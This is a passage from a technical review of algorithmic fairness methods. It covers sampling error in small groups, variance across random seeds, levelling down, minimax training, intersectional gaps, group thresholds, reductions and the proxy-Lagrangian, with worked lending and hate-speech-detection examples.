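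The formula for the standard error is unreliable in very small groups. If a model accepts all five positives in a group, the estimated standard error of the group's TPR is zero, although five people are too few for a precise estimate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) switches to a Bayesian interval when any of the counts behind a comparison is below 30. With a prior that treats every rate as equally likely, five acceptances out of five give an interval from 0.54 to almost 1. Some groups are too small for any result to show a significant disadvantage. If a model rejects 90% of people overall, Ferrara and colleagues calculate that a group needs at least 35 members to show one, even if the model rejects all of them.

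*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) shows the effect of such noise on an occupation classifier trained on samples of different sizes. For surgeons, the TPR was usually lower for one sex, but in some small samples the gap changed sign. At the smallest sample size, the classifier predicted only 41 surgeons in the test set. The author recommends the selection-rate gap for small datasets because it is more stable, but it measures something different from the TPR gap. The lender, for example, has a selection-rate gap of 0.20 and no TPR gap.

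Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if the model treats every group alike.

### Random seeds

A random seed determines a network's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, repeatedly trained a small network to predict income, using different seeds. They measured the gaps between women and men in true positive rate and false positive rate, and averaged the two. This average varied far more between runs than the F1 score did. It still varied widely when they trained with an equalised odds penalty, reweighted data or FairBatch.

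The order of the data caused most of the variation. Runs with the same order but different initial parameters had gaps that rose and fell together from one pass through the data to the next, with an average correlation of 0.94. With the same initial parameters but different orders, the correlation was 0.04. The share of predictions that changed was almost twice as high for the smallest group, women with high incomes, as for any other group.

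Comparing one run of each training method is therefore weak evidence of which method is fairer. If the gap has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ over seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so it must exceed $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma = 2.77\sigma$ to be distinguishable from variation between seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies this rule to speech models. For ethnicity, two runs had to differ by more than 0.30 on a normalised measure of the gap. To detect a difference of 0.5 on another measure, developers would need five seeds for ethnicity and 94 for accent. These estimates come from only six runs, and the paper treats them as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

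Published results vary in how well they pass this test. At one setting, Sahyouni and colleagues report an equalised odds gap of 0.052, with a standard deviation of 0.052 over five runs. On HateXplain, the largest gap between groups was 2.1 points smaller with GAP than with the class-wise loss, and the standard deviation was 0.6 with each. That difference exceeds 2.77 × 0.6 = 1.7, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain it.

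More seeds do not make up for a small test set, because every model is tested on the same few people. Suppose the lender's TPR gap has a standard deviation of 0.04 over seeds. Combining this with the sampling error of 0.098 gives a standard error of about 0.106 for one seed and about 0.100 for the average of five. Sampling error limits what the lender knows about the model it has trained, while the spread over seeds indicates how much the gap could change when it retrains.

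Reporting only the best seed is misleading. If the measured gap averages 0.08 across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, the smallest of ten gaps will be about 0.034 on average, even though all ten models come from the same method. Developers should choose a seed using validation data and report the spread across all seeds.

Ganesh and colleagues estimate this spread with less compute by measuring the gap after each pass through the data in a single run, once accuracy has settled. The gaps from one run had nearly the same distribution as those from 200 separate runs. The researchers tested this on small networks, so developers of larger models should check it with a few full runs. They also found that one more pass through the data in a chosen order could make a model much fairer or much less fair with little effect on overall performance. A reviewer who can retrain the model has some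 protection against a result produced this way.

### Levelling down

Suppose a screening model finds 90 of the 100 people with cancer in group A and 60 of the 100 in group B. In group B, the 50 people just below the threshold include 15 with cancer, and the next 150 below them include another 15. In group A, the 25 people just above the threshold include 15 with cancer, and the next 20 above them include another 15. The table shows the effect of moving the groups' thresholds past these people.

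| Change | TPR in A | TPR in B | Missed cancers | Change in false alarms | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower A to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 80 | −15 | +15 |
| Move both to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50 | +25 | +25 |
| Raise B to 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 20 | +170 | +140 |
| Raise B to 0.75 only | 0.90 | 0.75 | 35 | +35 | +20 |

Three of the changes achieve equal opportunity. The most accurate of them lowers group A's TPR to 0.60, which misses 30 more cancers and helps nobody in group B. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that parity methods often have this effect because parity does not specify the level at which groups should be equal. Developers then pick the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion, and changing the decisions the model is least sure about loses the least accuracy. Lowering the better-served group's rate changes decisions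 near the threshold, while raising the other group's rate to match requires changing decisions about which the model is more confident.

Parity rules out the option in the last row because it leaves a gap of 0.15 between the groups. Yet that option results in fewer missed cancers and fewer total errors than moving both groups to 0.75, and group B does equally well under either.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits. With Fairlearn on the Adult data, they enforced demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn. Each time, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's fell. Reweighting the German Credit data with AIF360 had the same effect. They acknowledge that a fall in one group's rate does not by itself show that it was unnecessary. They also cite computer vision work by Zietlow and colleagues, in which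 most methods improved equal opportunity while lowering every group's average true positive rate.

Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for each group, such as a TPR of at least 0.75. A developer can't meet that minimum by making another group worse off. On the Adult training data, minimum selection rates produced demographic parity without levelling down. A minimum TPR needs to be paired with a check on false positives, since a model that flags everyone has a TPR of 1.

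A loss for the better-served group can be justified when the resource is scarce. Raising group B's TPR to 0.75 means scanning 50 more people. If the clinic has room for only 25 more scans, group A must give up 25 for group B to reach that rate. Those scans go to group B, so group A's loss is not levelling down. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) argues that such limits must guide the choice of fairness method in practice, because without them an organisation could select everyone.

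Other fairness statistics can also favour a model that is worse for every group. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that requiring equal numbers from each group to reach a minimum standard can lower the number who reach it in every group. The same can happen when groups are compared by ratio. In an example from *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023), a model with true positive rates of 0.50 and 0.60 counts as fairer than one with rates of 0.65 and 0.95, although it is worse for both groups.

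### Minimising the worst group's error

Minimax fairness drops the comparison between groups and instead minimises the error of the worst-served group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \text{error}_g(\theta).$$

Suppose a developer can choose among three models, and the groups are the same size:

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Average error | Gap | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
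| Y | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Z | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Exact parity selects Y, while minimax selects Z, which is better than Y for both groups. A penalty on the gap would also select Z if its weight λ were between 0.1 and 0.7, but would select Y if λ were higher. Levelling down can therefore result from too high a penalty weight as well as from the criterion.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) explain in *Minimax Group Fairness* why Z has an advantage over Y. If a model has the same error $e$ in every group, the minimax model's highest group error is at most $e$, so no group does worse under minimax.

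The training method alternates between fitting a model to a weighted sum of the groups' errors and multiplying each group's weight by $e^{\eta\,\text{error}_g}$. With a step size $\eta$ of 1 and errors of 0.30 and 0.10, the weight of the group with the higher error grows by 22% relative to the other's in one round. The final classifier uses one of the fitted models at random for each decision, so two identical applicants may get different answers.

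On COMPAS, with groups defined by race and by sex, the minimax model had an error of about 0.325 for its worst-served group and as low as 0.295 for others. A method that equalised the errors gave every group an error of 0.38 to 0.39, so even the group worst served by the minimax model did better than it would have under parity. These errors were measured on the training data, so they show how well each method met its goal rather than how it would perform on new defendants.

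Minimax still needs a suitable measure of error. Refusing everyone in the lender's group B, for example, gives an error rate of only 0.10. Minimising the worst false negative rate alone is trivial, because accepting everyone makes it zero. Diana and colleagues therefore also minimise overall error while keeping each group's error, false positive rate or false negative rate below a chosen limit.

Another difficulty arises when one group is hard for any model to predict. If that group's error cannot fall below 0.30, a second group's error could be 0.10 or 0.29 without changing the objective, which is the highest group error. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimising the second-highest error next, then the third-highest, and so on.

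Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) applies the same idea to the training loss of neural networks. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO on its own fails in large networks. Such a network can fit every training example, so the training loss is close to zero in every group and leaves almost nothing to improve, even though some groups still do badly on new data. Strong regularisation or stopping training early raised the worst group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

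### Intersections of groups

Separate tests for sex and race can miss unequal treatment of one combination, the fairness gerrymandering described earlier. Suppose 500 creditworthy people apply for loans, and the lender accepts these numbers:

| | Black | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Men | 72 of 80 (90%) | 248 of 320 (78%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
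| All | 80 of 100 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

The TPR is 80% for women, men, Black people and white people, so equal opportunity penalties on sex and race would both be zero. But the lender accepts only 40% of creditworthy Black women. Their TPR is 42 points below everyone else's, with a standard error of 11 points, so even a sample of 20 creditworthy Black women is enough to show that the gap is real.

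*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) proves that the same problem can arise with a broad class of fairness measures. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Kearns and colleagues found that reweighting, adversarial debiasing and post-processing often meet the constraints for single attributes but leave substantial violations where those attributes intersect.

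Some measures multiply each group's gap by its share of the population to avoid false alarms in small groups. In the example, this reduces the gap for Black women from 0.42 to 0.017, because they are 4% of the creditworthy applicants. Ferrara and colleagues criticise this weighting for hiding severe unfairness to small groups, and instead test each gap against its own sampling error.

*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) notes that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, more than two for each of the 500 applicants. An auditor can instead train a second model to search for the subgroup with the largest gap. Some of the gaps it finds will be due to chance, so the auditor should confirm any finding on fresh data. If the gap is real, developers can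 add that subgroup to the penalty.

### Changes in the population

A model that passes a fairness test can become unfair when the population changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines what happens when a group's base rate changes but the features of its actual positives and actual negatives keep the same distributions. The group's TPR and FPR then stay the same, so equalised odds is satisfied exactly as well as before, but criteria that depend on the base rate can fail.

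Suppose a lender has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.10 in group A, and 0.80 and 0.30 in group B. With base rates of 0.50 in group A and 0.10 in group B, it accepts 35% of each group and satisfies demographic parity. If a recession cuts group A's base rate to 0.30 and the TPR and FPR stay the same, the lender accepts only 25% of group A, 10 percentage points less than group B, even though the model hasn't changed. In a real recession, the TPR could change too, because people who will still repay may have lower incomes, which would lower their scores.

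*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reweights the Adult and COMPAS data to simulate a change in group proportions, without retraining the model. Reviewers can use the same technique, but changing only the proportions leaves each group's TPR and FPR unchanged. A more demanding test also changes the mix within each group, for instance by giving more weight to younger applicants or to one region.

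Training for the worst group can help a model withstand such changes. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested this on income data in which one group, Black people with high incomes, made up about 1% of the records. Under the shift, the worst group's accuracy was 0.08 with ordinary training, 0.56 with group DRO and 0.61 with the paper's variant of group DRO. Average accuracy also rose, from 0.55 with ordinary training to 0.70 with group DRO and 0.71 with the variant.

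### How far results depend on the dataset

Good results on public datasets are weak evidence that a method will work on an organisation's own data. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) collected 44 datasets in a corpus called FairGround. They varied the sensitive attribute to create 136 test scenarios, then ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on each scenario with five seeds each, producing 5,440 models.

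No method was consistently best. Adversarial debiasing, a reductions method and a pre-processing method that learns fair representations tended to rank well, but their rankings varied considerably between scenarios. Many interventions changed the fairness or performance score by 0.01 or less. Every method's results varied with how well the other features predicted the sensitive attribute, while differences in base rates mattered for some methods and little for others.

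The seven methods did not include a soft-rate penalty or GAP, so the study does not rank the penalties in the earlier sections. Its warning still applies to them, since most of the evidence for them comes from a few datasets such as Adult and COMPAS. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) makes a similar objection to the benchmark by Han and colleagues, which found that HSIC had the best overall trade-off. The paper argues that the benchmark used a single hyperparameter setting and averaged results over datasets, which can hide large differences between them. A developer should therefore compare a few methods on the data the model will use, with the same tuning effort for each.

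## Deciding between a penalty, another method and another criterion

A developer may choose a criterion for good reasons and then find that the available penalties match it only loosely. One response is to switch to a criterion that gradient descent can follow more closely. Gupta and colleagues give the main reason to consider switching, which is that a lower training loss need not mean a fairer model when the loss only approximates the fairness measure. For example, some penalties for predictive parity made both the disparity and the predictions worse.

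But the convenience of a criterion's formula is no guide to who bears the errors. A lender that switched from equalised odds to equal accuracy could end up with a model whose errors are mostly refusals of good applicants in one group and mostly approvals of bad loans in the other. Requiring a differentiable form would also rule out very few criteria, since Buyl and colleagues provide one for every criterion in their framework, including those that their penalties failed to enforce. Developers should therefore choose the criterion according to the harm that errors cause, and use the available formulas to help choose the method. Several methods can work directly with counted decisions.

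### Separate thresholds for each group

The simplest alternative leaves the model alone and gives each group its own threshold. Suppose a lender has these scores for past applicants:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Group B | 0.80, 0.45, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.30, 0.10 |

The next table shows what different thresholds achieve, with group A's rate first.

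| Aim | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | TPR | FPR | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 and 0.25 | 0.00 and 0.25 | 4 |
| Fewest errors | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.00 and 0.75 | 0.00 and 0.25 | 2 |
| Equal opportunity, stricter in A | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.00 and 0.25 | 3 |
| Equal opportunity, looser in B | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.00 and 0.75 | 3 |
| Equalised odds | 0.75 or 0.25, by coin toss | 0.38 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 4 on average |

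Equal opportunity needs only one fixed threshold per group. The two solutions make the same number of errors, but the stricter one refuses a creditworthy applicant in group A and the looser one approves two more bad loans in group B.

Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because one threshold has to produce both the right TPR and the right FPR. No single threshold in group A gives a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25, but a coin toss between two thresholds does. Applicants who score above 0.75 always get a loan, those between 0.25 and 0.75 get a loan half the time, and the rest never do. Without the coin toss, the best thresholds that satisfy equalised odds make six errors instead of four.

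The scores in group A separate good and bad applicants perfectly, but the lender must still make mistakes there because the scores in group B are worse. Hardt and colleagues write that such a model must "classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group". They measured the cost on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups and a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. The table shows how much of the maximum profit the lender would keep.

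| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Hardt and colleagues also proved that thresholds can be as good as any other method. If the score is the true probability of repayment given the applicant's features and group, then some choice of group thresholds, with coin tosses where necessary, gives the lowest loss of any classifier that satisfies equalised odds. For an imperfect score, the extra loss is at most

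$$2\sqrt{2}\,d,$$

provided no error costs more than 1. Here $d$ is the largest difference between the acceptance rates of the actual and the ideal score, at any threshold and for any combination of group and true label. If $d$ is 0.02, the extra loss is at most 0.057. A developer cannot calculate $d$ without knowing the ideal score, so the theorem explains when thresholds should work but does not certify a particular model.

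Setting the thresholds requires labelled data that includes each person's group, and applying them requires knowing every new applicant's group. This is a serious obstacle where the law forbids collecting that information or using it in a decision. *CAFP* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging the model's predictions for each person and a counterfactual version of that person. However, if the two versions differ only in the sensitive attribute, averaging doesn't change the predictions of a model that never used the attribute, even when other features reveal it.

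### Retraining on reweighted data

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary training problems. The method repeats three steps:

1. Train a classifier on weighted data.
2. Count its actual decisions and calculate how far each group's rate is from the overall rate.
3. Raise the multipliers for the limits it breaks, which changes the weights for the next round.

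The training algorithm sees only weights and labels, so nobody has to differentiate the disparity. For equal opportunity, let $p_g$ be the share of all applicants who are actual positives in group $g$, and $p$ the share who are actual positives in any group. Accepting an actual positive in group $g$ then costs

$$\frac{\lambda_g}{p_g}-\frac{1}{p}\sum_h\lambda_h,$$

where a negative multiplier means that the group's TPR is too low. Refusing that person costs 1.

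For the lender from the first section, $p_A$ is 0.25, $p_B$ is 0.05 and $p$ is 0.30. Suppose the multiplier is −0.03 for group B and zero for group A. The cost of accepting a creditworthy applicant is then −0.60 + 0.10 = −0.50 in group B and 0.10 in group A. The training weight is the difference between the costs of refusing and accepting, so creditworthy applicants count 1.5 times in B and 0.9 times in A. If the multiplier for group B were −0.40, the cost of accepting a creditworthy applicant in A would be 1.33, more than the cost of refusing one. The next round would treat creditworthy people in A as defaulters, so reductions can level down too.

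The final classifier picks one of the trained models at random for each decision and does not need the applicant's group. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it comes close to the lowest possible error under the chosen limits, given enough data and a training algorithm that solves each weighted problem. A second version tries a grid of multipliers and keeps the best single model. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalised odds. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which takes too many training runs. *FIFA* (2022) still prefers the grid for large models, because the randomised version must store every trained model.

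Developers should check what the tolerance means in their software. Each limit compares one group's rate with the overall rate, so one group can be above the overall rate and another below it. *BiMi Sheets* warns that in AIF360's grid search, the difference between two groups can therefore be twice the number the user enters.

The method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and equal accuracy. It does not cover predictive parity or calibration, because both look only at people whom the model has scored or accepted in a certain way. Agarwal and colleagues list treatment equality as covered, but this seems to be a mistake. Equating two groups' ratios of false negatives to false positives gives

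$$\text{FN}_A\,\text{FP}_B=\text{FN}_B\,\text{FP}_A,$$

which multiplies unknown quantities together, while the method allows only linear conditions. Fixing the ratio in advance would make the condition linear, just as fixing the common value does for precision.

In tests on four datasets with logistic regression and boosted trees, the reductions method matched or beat group thresholds, reweighting and relabelling, within statistical uncertainty. Group thresholds removed the disparity but sometimes made more errors than the reductions method did at a similar disparity.

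### Surrogate gradients and true counts

Developers who train a network by gradient descent can keep the surrogate but limit its influence, by updating the multipliers of ordinary Lagrangian training from counted decisions. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, call this the proxy-Lagrangian. It uses two functions. The model's parameters minimise

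$$\lambda_0 L(\theta)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\tilde g_i(\theta),$$

while the weights $\lambda_i$ maximise

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,g_i(\theta).$$

The true violation $g_i$ is calculated by counting decisions, and the surrogate $\tilde g_i$ is a smooth function that is never smaller than $g_i$. The weights, including $\lambda_0$, are non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose the limit on a gap is 0.05, the actual gap is 0.03 and the surrogate gap is 0.20. A method that used the surrogate for both updates would compute a violation of 0.15 and keep increasing the penalty's weight. The proxy-Lagrangian uses the actual gap to set that weight, and since the model is 0.02 inside the limit, it shifts weight to the ordinary loss.

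Cotter and colleagues tested this on the Adult data with a linear model and a hinge surrogate. They required the true positive rate (TPR) of each of four groups (women, men, Black people and White people) to be at least 95% of the overall TPR. The table shows each group's TPR as a percentage of the overall TPR, on test data.

| Training method | Error rate | Women | Men | Black people | White people |
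|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Hinge for both updates | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Hinge for gradients, counts for weights | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

Using the hinge throughout overshot the target and raised the error rate by 1.3 points. The proxy-Lagrangian almost met the target without reducing accuracy. It met the limits on the training data but narrowly missed two on the test data, so a developer might set a slightly stricter limit in training. Its advantage would probably be smaller if the hinge were replaced with a sharpened sigmoid, which follows actual decisions more closely.

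True counts determine how strongly training enforces a constraint, but the surrogate determines the direction of each update, so true counts cannot correct a surrogate whose gradient points the wrong way. The formal guarantee applies to a random mixture of models and compares it only with models that satisfy the stricter surrogate limits. A linear program can reduce the mixture to at most one more model than there are constraints. Equalised odds with two groups has four constraints, because the TPR gap and the FPR gap each need a limit in both directions, so the mixture needs at most five models. In a longer paper, Cotter and colleagues also train single models, without guarantees, and note that precision can be constrained in this way but that the constraint may not hold on new data.

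### What each method requires

Every method in the table needs people's groups while the developer trains the model or sets the thresholds.

| Method | Other requirements | Group needed for each decision? | Random decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness penalty | A surrogate and control of the training loss | No | No |
| Group thresholds | Scores and labelled data | Yes | Often, for exact equalised odds |
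| Reductions, mixture of models | A learner that accepts weights, and many training runs | No | Yes |
| Reductions, grid search | The same, with few groups | No | No |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | A surrogate and control of training | No | Yes, for the guarantee |

Random decisions are awkward in lending, because a coin toss is not a satisfactory reason for refusing someone.

### The comparison by Cruz and Hardt

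Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that there were two flaws in earlier comparisons of training for fairness with a simple change of thresholds, which researchers long assumed was weaker. The comparisons set group thresholds for exact equality while allowing other methods some disparity. They also often started from different underlying models, so a method could win just because its model produced better scores.

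To fix the first flaw, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the most accurate group thresholds for which neither the TPRs nor the FPRs of any two groups differ by more than a chosen gap $r$. In their illustration, exact equality required random decisions, but allowing a gap of 0.05 did not.

To fix the second problem, they introduced "unprocessing", which means taking the scores of a model trained for fairness and choosing the threshold for each group that gives the fewest errors, ignoring fairness. The thresholds of 0.50 and 0.38 in the example above are of this kind. Unprocessing measures how accurate the underlying scores are, so models with different disparities can be compared.

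The main experiment used five prediction tasks from US census data, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each and four racial groups. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, using 50 random configurations of each of 20 algorithms. Four of the algorithms were ordinary (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression). The other 16 combined these with two pre-processing methods or three training-time methods (both versions of reductions, and FairGBM). Cruz and Hardt then took the single model with the most accurate unprocessed scores and adjusted its thresholds for every level of permitted disparity.

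On all five tasks, that one model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. The result also held with only two racial groups and on a medical survey, which brought the total to 11,000 models in 11 scenarios. Using thresholds also took much less computation, since the randomised version of reductions took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

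Training-time methods can be useful despite this result. On three of the five tasks, a fairness method produced the model with the best scores. These models were boosted trees, combined with a pre-processing step on two tasks and with grid search on one. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of these methods may improve the scores simply because they use more computation.

The study is also narrower than its conclusion may suggest. It covers equalised odds on tabular data, where boosted trees probably come close to the ideal score, not images or text. Cruz and Hardt cite theoretical counterexamples by Woodworth and colleagues in which thresholds are not optimal. None of the 20 algorithms was a neural network with a soft-rate penalty. Most importantly for lenders, the winning method uses race in every decision, so the study does not show which method is best when the decision-maker cannot use race.

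Later work supports using the two approaches for different purposes. *FedFACT* (2025), a paper on training models across organisations that do not pool their data, describes post-processing as needing little computation but unable to remove bias from a model's internal representations. This limitation matters if other systems will reuse the representations, but it is a weaker objection if only the final decision matters.

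Combining fairness training with post-processing has not brought much benefit. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models on two tabular datasets until their disparity fell below a set level, and then applied post-processing. The combination usually performed better than one method alone and worse than the other. This is a reason for developers who can use group thresholds to try them on an unpenalised model first.

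### Decision table

For each criterion, the table gives its form, the results for its penalties and the most promising alternative. "Absent" means that no single group statistic captures the criterion.

| Criterion | Form | Penalty that fits | How well it has worked | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Linear | KL projection, or HSIC if the threshold may move | Large reductions with little loss of performance | Group thresholds |
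| Equal opportunity | Linear | KL projection on soft TPRs | Well, but less so in groups with few positives | Group thresholds, with no coin toss |
| Equalised odds | Linear, with two rates | Separate penalties on TPR and FPR gaps, or Wasserstein for boosted trees | Gap cut from 22.7 to 3.1 points with trees; smaller gains in constrained networks | Group thresholds with a small tolerance, or reductions |
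| Equal accuracy | Linear | Soft accuracy, or GAP without class weights | GAP nearly closed two gaps, about half of it by lowering the larger group's accuracy | Reductions |
| Predictive parity | Linear-fractional | SmoothMax | Small, inconsistent gains | Post-processing with a fixed precision, or a minimum precision |
| False omission parity | Linear-fractional | SmoothMax | Probably much like predictive parity | A fixed limit on the false omission rate |
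| Treatment equality | Linear-fractional | SmoothMax | Small, inconsistent gains | Reductions with a fixed ratio |
| Equal calibration | Absent | None of the penalties above | – | Recalibrating each group's scores |
| Minimum TPR | Linear | Squared shortfall below the minimum | The proxy-Lagrangian nearly met a similar limit | Group thresholds |
| Fair rankings | Depends on the statistic | A smooth version of rank | – | – |
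| Fair generated text | Depends on the statistic | Gap in expected scores | – | – |

The group thresholds in the last column are an option only if the decision-maker is allowed to use group membership. Otherwise, reductions or the proxy-Lagrangian replace them.

Rankings and generated text need an extra step because neither is a yes-or-no decision. A candidate's rank is one plus the number of candidates with higher scores:

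$$\text{rank}_i=1+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[s_j>s_i].$$

A candidate's rank depends on how many other candidates' scores $s_j$ exceed the candidate's own score $s_i$. This count has no usable gradient, but a developer could replace each step in it with a sigmoid of $s_j-s_i$ and penalise the difference between groups' average soft ranks. Average rank may still be the wrong statistic if employers look only at the first ten names.

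For text, the developer first needs a score $r$ for each answer, such as 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 if it helps. The score itself need not be differentiable. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer $x$, so the expected score has the gradient

$$E\left[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\right],$$

which the developer can estimate from sampled answers. The difference between two groups' expected scores then works like a gap in soft rates. The estimate is noisy, and the result can be no fairer than the rule that assigns the scores.

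### A lending case

A hypothetical US mortgage lender records applicants' sex and has reliable repayment data. As in the earlier discussion of lending, it chooses equalised odds with a limit on defaults. Judging by the credit-score study, equal opportunity would cost the lender less. But Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that under equal opportunity, people who would default get loans more easily if they belong to a minority group, and those loans can do lasting damage.

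Group thresholds are the table's first suggestion, but setting different thresholds for women and men carries a legal risk. The lender therefore needs a method that uses sex only in training, and should take legal advice about that too. It also wants to give every refused applicant a reason, which rules out a random mixture of models. With boosted trees, that leaves grid search or a Wasserstein penalty. In the Tennessee income test, the Wasserstein penalty closed the equalised odds gap and grid search did not, so the lender should try both on its own data. With a neural network, it can use separate TPR and FPR penalties, or a single model from the proxy-Lagrangian.

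The default limit does not need a linear-fractional penalty. To require that 82% of approved borrowers repay, the lender can fix that number and impose

$$\sum_{i\in g}\hat Y_i\,(Y_i-0.82)\ge 0$$

in each group. In group B of the original example, 16 of 70 approved borrowers repay, so the sum is 16 − 0.82 × 70 = −41.4 and the lender is far from meeting the limit.

Group thresholds remain useful as a benchmark even if the lender never applies them to customers. Calculating them on past data shows roughly how much accuracy the lender must give up to meet equalised odds with the present scores. If the penalised model loses far more, the lender should look for a better penalty or better tuning, though some of the extra loss may arise because the model makes decisions without knowing the applicant's sex.

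### A target-detection case

For the reasons given earlier, a platform that detects which groups a post is about should aim for equalised odds in moderation and can aim for equal accuracy in a recommender.

Group thresholds are much easier to use here than in lending, because the model already has a separate output for each group. The platform can give each output its own threshold without knowing anything about the people involved.

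Gupta and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every output, so they did not test this obvious competitor to GAP, but their figures suggest that it could do well. On the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the model without a fairness penalty had an average TPR of 0.58 and an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, which implies an average TNR of about 0.97. On average, it missed 42% of the posts about a group and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. Lower thresholds would catch more of the missed posts and probably raise balanced accuracy, perhaps most for the groups with the fewest posts.

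GAP could still be better, because it changes the scores as well as the decisions. Cruz and Hardt also did not run tests on text. The platform can find out by training one model with a penalty and one without, choosing the thresholds for each output on validation data, and comparing the two at the same permitted disparity. The penalised model should use the class-wise loss for moderation, and soft accuracy or GAP without class weights for the recommender.
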